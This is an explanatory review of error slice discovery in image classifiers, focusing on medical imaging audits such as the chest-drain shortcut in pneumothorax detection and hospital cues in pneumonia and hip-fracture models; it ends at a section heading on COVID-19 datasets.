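# Embedding-Based Error Slice Discovery in Vision and Medical Imaging Models

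## What an error slice is and why average scores hide it

Error slice discovery means finding the kinds of cases on which a machine-learning model fails far more often than its overall score suggests. Most of the research is on image classifiers, and many of the examples come from medicine. A model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays may score well on a whole test set and still miss many of the patients who have not yet been treated. Engineers can directly check a group they already suspect, so slice discovery is meant for groups nobody has thought to check. Most methods search embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its inputs, for regions where errors cluster.

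### What a classifier does and how people score it

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories. In medicine there are often just two, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and "no pneumothorax". The classifiers discussed here are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers, each computing new numbers from the ones it receives. Developers train such a network on thousands of images with known labels, adjusting its weights to make the average mismatch between scores and labels as small as they can.

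The user turns a score into a yes or no by picking a threshold. Sensitivity is then the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

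A model with a very high AUROC can still have only ordinary precision and sensitivity. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tested how well a widely used pretrained network picked out cars among the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Its AUROC was 0.9977, yet no threshold gave both sensitivity and precision above 85%, precision being the share of flagged pictures that really show cars. At the usual threshold the network made 155 mistakes, and looking through them by eye was a slow way to find a pattern. An automated search found groups with something in common, including photographs taken from inside a car and photographs of racing cars.

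### Slices and error slices

A slice is a group of examples that share a characteristic a person can name, such as photographs of vintage cars or chest X-rays without a drain. "Subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" mean much the same thing. An error slice is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on the data as a whole.

Researchers differ over how much worse a model must perform on a group for it to count as an error slice, and over what to compare the group with. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a slice with everything outside it and requires the drop to exceed a tolerance, set at 10 percentage points of accuracy in its experiments. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) compares a group with the whole class it belongs to and leaves the cut-off open, with 20 points as an example. The two gaps differ in size by an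 amount calculated below.

The images in an error slice must share a nameable characteristic. Otherwise, the set of all a classifier's mistakes would be an ideal error slice, with an accuracy of zero, even though nobody could act on it. Researchers therefore look for coherence, the degree to which the members of a discovered slice share one nameable characteristic. The characteristic may be visible in the image or a fact about the patient, and an image can belong to several slices at once.

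Medical labels are often broad enough to contain many slices. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. They call it hidden stratification when a class contains unlabelled subgroups like these and performance differs between them in ways that matter.

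### The arithmetic of the average

In a hypothetical test, a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients who all have a collapsed lung. Doctors have already treated 800 of them, and the model detects the condition in 760 of these (95%). The other 200 are untreated, and the model detects it in only 100 (50%). Its overall sensitivity is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%, which looks respectable but hides that the model misses half of the patients who most need help. These untreated patients are a fifth of the total but account for 100 of the 140 misses.

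Overall sensitivity is simply the average of the slices' sensitivities, each weighted by the slice's share of the patients:

overall = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

Sensitivity for untreated patients is 36 points below overall sensitivity and 45 points below sensitivity for treated patients. The first gap always equals the second multiplied by the share of patients outside the slice. A failing slice therefore lowers the overall score less when it is smaller. If untreated patients were 5% of the test set instead of 20%, overall sensitivity would rise to about 93% with no change in the model. A rival model that detected 99% of treated patients but only 40% of untreated ones would score 87.2% overall, and a developer who compared only overall sensitivity would choose it. In an emergency department where 800 of every 1,000 such patients had not yet had treatment, the original model's sensitivity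 would fall to 59%. AUROC is also an average weighted by slice size when the slices divide only the positive cases and share one pool of negatives, since a random positive case then comes from each slice in proportion to its size.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that serious disease is usually less common than mild disease, so in medicine the small slice is often the dangerous one. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that developers report sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, with confidence intervals, alongside the global AUROC. This is sound advice, but developers can follow it only if they know what the subgroups are.

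### Why a slice fails

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four characteristics that make a model likely to fail on a slice: few examples, unreliable labels, subtle visual signs, and a misleading feature that the model relies on.

Rarity hurts a group's accuracy when a network is trained to minimise average error, because getting a tiny group right barely lowers that average. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) analyses a constructed case where each class holds a common and a rare group. It proves that as the rare groups' share of the data shrinks towards zero, a simple model's accuracy on them after ordinary training shrinks towards zero in proportion. By contrast, a training method that minimises the error of the worst-off group approaches perfect accuracy on the same data. Because the case is artificial, the proof shows that the effect is possible but gives little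 indication of its usual size. As a real example, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites skin-disease classifiers that do worse on darker skin, which is scarce in their training images.

Wrong labels harm both training and evaluation. If many training images of one kind are mislabeled, the network learns the wrong answer for that kind. If the test images are mislabeled in the same way, correct predictions count as errors, and a search may return a slice where the labels are wrong, not the model. Several of the car detector's 155 "mistakes" were photographs of cars labeled as something else in ImageNet.

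Subtle signs are a different problem, because more examples may not solve it. Sohoni and colleagues describe inherent hardness, where some groups within a class look so much like another class that no model could classify all their images correctly. They contrast this with imbalance, which a developer can correct once the groups are known.

The last cause is the spurious cue, or shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the condition. The best-known example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Another is the surgical mark that some dermatologists draw beside a suspicious mole. A model that relies on such a cue misses sick patients who lack it and raises false alarms over healthy patients who have it. Eyuboglu and colleagues deliberately induced such false alarms by training a necktie detector on portraits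 in which neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together. The detector's specificity was 99.1% overall but about 50% among people wearing glasses.

These causes overlap in practice. When a cue and a label usually occur together, few positive cases lack the cue, so the slice without it is normally rare too.

### Why the records often do not reveal it

Metadata are the recorded facts about an example, such as the patient's age and sex, the hospital, the scanner or the view. If the metadata identify a slice, developers can check whether the model fails on it with a few lines of code. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate each relevant subset this way and notes that they need the metadata to do so.

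Datasets often lack the metadata needed to identify error slices. Many chest X-ray collections, for instance, do not record which patients have a drain. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, observe that metadata are much scarcer in applied work than in the standard benchmarks, and that collecting the right kind requires anticipating every relevant failure. Developers who could do that would have little need for a discovery method.

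Some direct evidence also suggests that rich metadata can miss large differences in performance. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on a chest X-ray collection with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex, other illnesses and image artefacts. No group of test images defined by those attributes had very poor results. Clustering the images instead produced some groups with accuracy below 60%, while most were near 90%. Some of that contrast may come from the clustering method, which sorts images partly by the model's own prediction. If the condition is uncommon, a cluster made up mainly of positive predictions will have low accuracy for any imperfect model. The result is therefore better evidence that the recorded attributes fail to identify where the model does badly than that each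 low-scoring cluster is a slice somebody could name.

### Embeddings, and why similar images lie together

If the records do not mark the slice, we have to find it from the images. Raw pixels are a poor guide, since moving a camera slightly changes nearly all of them. The network's internal representation is a better one. The layer just before a classifier's output summarises the image in a fixed number of values (4,096 in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier). This list of values is the embedding, and we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per value. The final layer computes weighted sums of these values and turns them into scores.

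Because the last step is so simple, the earlier layers have to separate the classes. They learn to respond to features that help with this, so images with the same features produce similar responses and have nearby embeddings. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the standard way to see this, which is to find the training images whose embeddings are closest to that of a test image.

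A network trained only to separate sick patients from healthy ones isn't trained to keep different kinds of sick patients apart. Late in training, the embeddings of training images with the same label also shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether differences within a class survive this. They merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs (airplanes with dogs, for example) and trained a network on only the merged labels. Clustering the embeddings within each merged class recovered the original categories so well that a simple classifier trained on the recovered labels reached 93% accuracy on new images, nearly as high as with ordinary training. However, airplanes and dogs differ far more than an X-ray with a thin tube differs from one without.

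Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a model errs more on one group within a class than on another, the two groups' embeddings must be distributed differently, regardless of how different the groups look. The model's prediction is a fixed function of the embedding, so if the two groups had the same distribution of embeddings, they would have the same error rate. The larger the gap in accuracy, the more the distributions must differ.

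The groups must differ along the direction that decides the answer, but the failing group need not form a tight cluster. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variation, such as differences in how a machine acquired the image, and that embeddings therefore often suppress the irregularities behind a failure. For example, blurred images may land on the wrong side of the boundary while nothing in the embedding marks them as blurred. They would then be mixed in with other errors.

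This is one reason some methods use an external embedding from a separate pretrained network instead of the model's own. A popular choice is CLIP, which places images and sentences in one space, so a phrase near a cluster can serve as its description. An external embedding may preserve the blur, but it may also preserve a lot of information unrelated to the model's errors.

### The usual procedure

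A slice discovery method takes a trained model and labelled data and returns candidate error slices without needing group labels. Most published methods follow some version of four steps.

1. Embed. Pass images that the model did not see in training through a network and keep the embedding of each. Training images are less useful, because a network may fit them almost perfectly and leave few errors to study.
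2. Reduce the dimensions. Compress each long list of numbers into a short one while keeping neighbours together, because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions. Eyuboglu and colleagues keep 128 numbers per image. Plumb and colleagues keep two, which also lets a person see the images laid out on a plane. Some methods skip this step.
3. Cluster. Group the points that lie close together, often within one class at a time, and often with the model's prediction as an additional coordinate so that similar errors attract each other.
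4. Rank by error. Put the most worrying clusters at the top of the list. Plumb and colleagues multiply a cluster's error rate by its number of errors.

If a clustering happened to separate the two groups in the invented hospital data, the untreated patients would score 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the treated patients 0.05 × 40 = 2. A stray cluster of ten images with nine errors would score 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the rule ranks large problems above small, extreme ones.

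A person then looks at the top clusters and tries to describe what the images in each have in common. This description can mislead, since the algorithm selected the images partly because the model got them wrong. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would suggest that the model always fails on such pictures. The remedy is to write down the description, collect new images that fit it, and measure the model's performance on them.

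Different kinds of evidence can settle different parts of the question of whether error slice discovery works. Radiologists who review a model's mistakes by hand can establish that error slices occur in medical models and matter to patients, but only for patterns they happen to notice. Tests of one model across hospitals and devices can expose reliance on local cues, but often don't show which patients suffer for it. To count how many slices a method misses, experimenters have to know the slices beforehand, so they deliberately build a failure into a model, though it is uncertain whether these planted slices resemble natural ones. User studies can measure whether people who look at the clusters reach correct conclusions. Runs on real chest X-ray collections can turn up slices that nobody planted, but there is no list of true slices to check them against. Repair experiments test whether knowing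 the slice helps to improve the model, and reports from companies and regulators can show whether anyone relies on these methods outside research. The smallest body of work applies these methods to language models, where the inputs are text and a wrong answer is often harder to define.

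## Radiologists' audits of medical image classifiers

Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, wrote the hidden stratification study mentioned above with three machine-learning researchers, Jared Dunnmon, Gustavo Carneiro and Christopher Ré. They posted it as a preprint in 2019 and presented a longer version in April 2020 at CHIL, a conference on machine learning and health.

### Three ways to look for failing subgroups

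Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find out whether a model fails on part of a class. All three need extra work only on the test images, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

In schema completion, experts list the subgroups that matter before they see any results, and then label every test image with its subgroup. A professional body could agree on such a list, so developers would know in advance what they had to report. However, the list can miss subgroups its writers didn't think of, and a new treatment can make it outdated. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, give the example of a skin-cancer classifier whose developers sorted lesions into more than 2,000 diagnostic categories but tested the classifier on only three broad ones. Even the 2,000 categories left out the surgical skin markings that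 make similar models fail.

In error auditing, an expert looks for differences between the images that the model got wrong and those it got right. The expert labels only the subgroups that look worrying, which takes less work than labeling all of them.

Later researchers called algorithmic measurement "slice discovery." A program, usually a clustering algorithm, searches for subgroups, but it can find only those that are separated in the embedding.

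### Subgroups that experts labelled beforehand

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first studied photographs whose subgroups were already known. CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 small pictures in 100 categories, grouped into 20 broad classes of five. The researchers trained a network on the broad classes only and measured its accuracy on each category. In some classes, accuracy on the worst category was more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on the whole class. When they randomly shuffled the category labels within each class, the variance in accuracy between the groups fell by 66% on average, so chance explains only a minor part of these differences.

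They also deliberately made models less accurate on chosen subgroups. Removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but on marine mammals as a whole only from 69% to 65%. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain pictures in training lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, and on their class as a whole from 87% to 82%.

The first medical test concerned a network that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, with an AUROC of 0.994. Oakden-Rayner sorted the fractures by location and by how far the broken bone had moved. Sensitivity was 0.981 on all 643 fractures, 0.911 on the 81 cervical ones (through the neck of the thigh bone) and 0.900 on the 38 subtle ones. Both gaps were statistically significant. The number of misses follows from these figures:

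all fractures: 643 × 0.019 ≈ 12 misses

subtle fractures: 38 × 0.100 ≈ 4 misses

Subtle fractures are therefore 6% of the cases but about a third of the misses, and their share of the misses may be higher. The four grades of displacement, from subtle to severe, together cover all 643 fractures, and their published sensitivities imply only about 8 misses in total. Subtle fractures would then be nearly half of the misses, so the two sets of figures can't both be exact.

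These samples are small, and four misses in 38 cases are compatible with a true miss rate of about 4% to 24%. The subgroup AUROCs also did not differ significantly from the overall AUROC. At a threshold with 50% specificity, the network found every cervical fracture and 95% of subtle fractures, so the failure depends partly on the threshold, which AUROC does not show.

In MURA, a public set of bone and joint X-rays, the labels cause part of the problem. Radiologists labelled each case only "normal" or "abnormal" during their routine work. Oakden-Rayner had earlier reviewed a sample and recorded what each abnormality was. Of the X-rays judged in this review to show degenerative joint disease, only 60% had originally been labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures and 85% of those with metalwork such as screws and plates.

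The researchers trained a network on 13,942 MURA cases and tested it on 714. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metalwork and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Metalwork was the smallest of the three subgroups and degenerative disease the largest, so rarity cannot explain the difference. Metal is bright and sharply outlined on an X-ray, while worn joints look much like healthy ones. If the 714 test cases have the same labelling faults, they also account for some of the gap. The researchers consider the MURA result clinically unimportant because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. They suspect the labels are poor for the same reason, since radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports.

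### The chest drain

For the audit by eye, the researchers used a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The model was a reproduction of CheXNet, a network trained on that collection. Oakden-Rayner reviewed its false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not, so the team could measure this pattern.

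The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. At 50% specificity, the network detected 99% of pneumothorax cases with a drain and 85% of those without one.

The gap matters because a drain, which lets out the air trapped around the lung, shows that someone has already found and treated the collapsed lung. An automatic detector would help the patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) searched 20,000 X-ray studies for collapsed lungs that the radiologists' reports had not mentioned. They excluded every study in which their software detected a drain, because the doctors already knew about those cases. The software flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed nine missed cases.

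Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that precision was 0.90 on cases with drains and 0.60 on those without. This comparison exaggerates the failure, and the AUROCs are a better guide, because precision depends on how many true cases a group contains. In their test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, four times as many as had none. If both groups share the same false alarms, a model equally sensitive to both would still have a precision of 0.90 on cases with drains and about 0.69 on those without.

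The medical results are the same in the preprint and the CHIL version, which adds the CIFAR-100 experiments and more detail on the hip fractures. The preprint gives performance differences of "up to 20%" on clinically important subgroups, while the CHIL abstract has "over 20%" and the body of that paper "up to 20%". "Up to 20%" fits the drain result better, since the fall in AUROC from 0.94 to 0.77 is 17 points, or 18% in relative terms. The preprint also describes treated patients as at much less risk of harm, which became "almost no risk" in the CHIL version. The earlier wording is safer, since a drain can slip or become blocked.

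### Repeating the measurement

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the comparison with models trained on CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from Stanford. Two data science students without medical experience labelled the drains in the CheXpert images and discarded any they could not agree on. For the NIH images, the team used Oakden-Rayner's labels. Each test set had 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and only the share of pneumothorax cases with drains varied between sets.

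With 24,000 training images, the AUROC on CheXpert was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. On the NIH images, the same models scored 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66. Six times as much training data raised every score but only narrowed the gap between the all-drain and no-drain conditions from 10 to 8 points on CheXpert and from 17 to 16 on the NIH images.

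None of the 300 negative X-rays in these tests showed a drain. A program that only detected drains would therefore have scored a perfect 1.0 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains and 0.5 when none did. The real models' scores were far from both figures, so the models probably used the drain as one clue among several.

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained their own network on the NIH collection and compared both groups with the same healthy patients. Graf and colleagues tested CheXNet on 1,962 X-rays whose labels radiologists had settled. All the results agree in direction.

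| Study | Training data | Test data | AUROC with drains | AUROC without drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Murali and colleagues | NIH | NIH | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Graf and colleagues | NIH | radiologist-checked set | 0.91 | 0.82 |

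A more recent paper, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), may offer only weak evidence of an exception. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of MedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, and found AUROCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The group with drains also contains 10,494 X-rays that show a drain and no pneumothorax. If they computed the AUROC within each group, as the set-up suggests, a drain could not help to tell X-rays with pneumothorax from those without, so the small gap is weak evidence that the model ignores drains. Their drain labels for the negative cases, which another network produced, were also unreliable. Three of the five images they checked by eye were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

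### Shortcut or harder cases?

The performance gap between collapsed lungs with and without a drain may arise because the network relies on the drain, or because untreated collapsed lungs are smaller and harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists also often miss small untreated collapsed lungs, and that this may exaggerate the gap.

Other results suggest that difficulty is not the only reason classifiers do worse on pneumothoraces without drains. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* sorted pneumothoraces by size and found that CheXNet did poorly on those without drains at every size. One of Graf and colleagues' own networks scored 0.941 both with and without drains, on a test set where CheXNet had a gap of 10 points. Those untreated cases were evidently not too hard for a network to detect, though there were only 39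 of them. The best evidence comes from patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, because difficulty gives a network no reason to score them higher than other negative cases. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found that its network did score them higher. Difficulty and reliance on drains probably both play a part, and an audit that only compares sensitivities cannot show how much each contributes.

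### How many patients had a drain

The share of pneumothorax cases with a drain determines how much the average hides, and researchers disagree about it. Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of the cases in the 2019 test set. Graf and colleagues' test set happens to have the same share, with 156 of 195. Yet Olesen and colleagues, using later labels for the same NIH collection, report 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women. They point out the discrepancy themselves and advise caution. (The difference between the sexes comes up again with their slice discovery results.)

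The 80% and the figures below 50% describe different patients, which explains much of the difference between them. The later labels come from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues, 2023), which started with the 5,302 NIH images marked as pneumothorax and removed the 1,592 that Oakden-Rayner had already labelled, along with any others of the same patients. Two of the researchers, neither with medical training, labelled the remaining 3,709 and kept the 3,543 on which both were certain.

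In the split supplied with the NIH collection, pneumothorax appears in 10.4% of the test images but only 3.1% of the training images, according to Pedersen and colleagues' counts. This could be because the test set has more repeat images of the same sick patients. Hospitals X-ray patients with drains repeatedly to check on the lung, so such a test set would also have more images with drains. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation.

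The non-experts and the radiologist may also have labelled drains differently. Damgaard and colleagues trained a drain detector on the non-expert labels. Its AUROC was 0.92 on held-out non-expert labels, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two batches of the radiologist's labels, so the two kinds of label clearly refer to much the same thing. But AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the images, so it would not show whether the non-experts had consistently overlooked the faintest drains. The labels cannot be compared directly because the two sets share no images.

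If the 80% holds for all 1,592 of the radiologist's images, the share with drains across both sets is between 54% and 59%. The 2019 AUROCs also fit a lower share. If both groups have the same negatives, an 80% share would give a weighted average of 0.91, while a share of about 59% would give the reported 0.87. The same calculation on Graf and colleagues' figures for CheXNet almost exactly matches their reported overall AUROC. The 2019 mismatch may instead arise because the two groups had different negatives. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not depend on the share, but 80% is a poor estimate for the whole NIH collection.

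### Clustering after the fact

After finding these subgroups by hand, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether a simple algorithm could recover them. For each class, they applied k-means clustering to the network's embeddings of the test images. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

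They ran it with two, three, four and five clusters. In each run they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and kept the two whose error rates differed most. Of the four resulting pairs, they chose the one whose centres were farthest apart.

For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. The method also partly recovered some CIFAR-100 categories. Bears, for example, made up 20% of their class overall, but 36% of its high-error cluster and 6% of its low-error cluster.

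The method failed on MURA, where metalwork made up 29% of one returned cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease 12% and 8%. Since degenerative disease accounts for 43% of abnormal cases overall, most of these cases were presumably in clusters that the selection rule discarded. A developer who relied on the two returned clusters would therefore have missed the subgroup on which the network did worst.

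Even the pneumothorax result is weaker than it seems, because a cluster made up mostly of untreated patients may not contain most of the untreated patients. Treated patients made up 17% of the high-error cluster, 84% of the other cluster and 80% of all pneumothorax cases. If the two clusters held all the cases, the high-error cluster would have held only about 6% of them, and about a quarter of the untreated patients. With more than two clusters, its share of the untreated patients could be higher.

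More importantly, the radiologist saw the pattern first, and the team counted drains in the clusters because he had already told them that drains mattered. They did not test whether someone unaware of the drains could identify what the high-error cluster's members had in common. That would have been harder, because the common feature is the absence of a drain, and people are slow to notice what is missing. The team had also tuned the clustering settings, though only coarsely. They call the method a first attempt and leave open whether such clusters would be useful in practice.

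Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues projected their network's embeddings into two dimensions. X-rays with and without pneumothorax separated clearly, but pneumothorax cases with and without drains largely overlapped. This does not contradict the 2019 result, because the projection loses information and they used a different network. But it suggests that a network can have a large performance gap between pneumothorax patients with and without drains even if the two groups don't form separate clusters.

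### What an audit by eye can and cannot show

The drain audit is convincing because the researchers tested the hypothesis that came from Oakden-Rayner's reading of the errors. They labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set and measured the difference between cases with and without drains. Describing only the missed cases would not have shown whether untreated patients were overrepresented among the errors or just common in the test set.

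An audit is much worse at finding small groups. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon say that it can reveal only effects large enough to show up in the number of images a person can reasonably review. For example, if a rare type of disease makes up 1% of the positive cases and the model misses it five times as often as the average case, it would account for 5% of the misses, or two or three images in a sample of 50. An auditor would have to realise that those few images belonged together. Some groups may not be recognisable on an X-ray, and neither a radiologist nor an algorithm that uses only the images could find those.

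The 2019 study also did not measure how often an audit fails. One radiologist looked at one model's errors and found one important pattern. Nobody knows whether a second radiologist would have found the same pattern, or how many others went unnoticed. Researchers still study this pattern, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) again uses pneumothorax and chest drains as its test bed. The study used Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' labels to train a drain detector for the rest of CheXpert, and built training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain.

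Because patient groups overlap, an auditor may attribute even a well-measured performance gap to the wrong feature. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. In the same analysis, density and race had no significant association with misses. An auditor who looked only at the missed cases could easily have attributed them to the wrong feature.

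Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend combining the two methods. Auditors would begin with a list of subgroups that experts consider dangerous or likely to fail, look for clusters of errors that don't fit the list, and add any they find. This would probably catch more than either method alone. It would still miss any cue that all the test images share, such as a marker that one hospital puts on every X-ray. Researchers need images from elsewhere to find such cues.

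## Tests across hospitals and devices

Hospitals differ in their scanners, staff habits and patients, and a network can detect traces of all three in an image. An internal test uses new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, so a cue specific to those hospitals works as well in the test as it did in training. An external test uses images from other hospitals, where the cue may be missing or may be associated with different patients.

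### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the whole NIH collection, 42,396 images from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The researchers trained networks of CheXNet's design on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept Indiana as an external test. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia:

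| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks with one training hospital each did worse at the other's hospital. The network with both scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but within either hospital it was no better than the network trained there alone. Its high score therefore came mostly from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. For a rule that gives only two scores, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a program that ignored the X-ray and looked only at the hospital's name would get

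(0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues ran such a program and measured 0.861.

A network can only use this shortcut if it can recognise the hospital. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians place on the film to mark left or right were an obvious clue, but other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 sampled NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital.

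The researchers then deliberately varied the link between hospital and disease. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, pooled internal test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
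| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the best evidence in the study, since changing only the hospitals' rates raised the internal score by up to 16 points. It is less certain that the imbalance made the networks worse at Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) and 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

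Using data from only one hospital would not have removed the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). When the researchers looked through the images, they found that the task was easy because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

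### Scanners and hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. The models predicted fracture, five patient traits such as age and a recent fall, and 14 facts about the patient's care, such as the scanner, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order "priority". They predicted all 20 better than chance, identifying the scanner model perfectly (AUROC 1.00) but fractures only moderately well (0.78). A separate model, given only the facts about care that staff knew when they took the X-ray, predicted fractures better (0.89), and adding the image did not improve it.

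To find out how much the image model depended on these variables, the researchers rebuilt the test set. They kept all 207 X-rays with a fracture and paired them with fracture-free X-rays that were as similar as possible on the recorded variables.

| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Same on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
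| Same on patient traits and care | 0.52 |

Once scanner, priority and the other variables were no longer correlated with fracture, the model did no better than chance. A developer who had matched patients only on age and sex would have missed this.

However, this result comes from a weak model. To save time, the researchers took a network pretrained on everyday photographs, compressed its embedding of each X-ray to ten numbers and trained only a simple final step on them. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the model had a lot of information about scanners and probably little about bones. It also had only 572 fractures to learn from.

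Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on the Adelaide hip-fracture network, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That network was trained on about twice as many images, with a higher fracture rate (12% against 3%), and its input was an enlarged crop of the hip joint instead of the whole film. The Adelaide records also had fewer variables to match on. The same network missed a tenth of the subtle fractures in the audit described earlier, so a model can pass a test for hospital cues and still have an error slice with a different cause.

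A cue that predicts disease can still mislead the doctor who uses the model. A doctor who sees a high fracture score and knows that the patient is old and has fallen will treat these as separate pieces of evidence, although the score may already reflect the age and the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the score and the patient traits as independent. Its AUROC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the patient traits together, so the loss here was small.

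### COVID-19 datasets from separate sources

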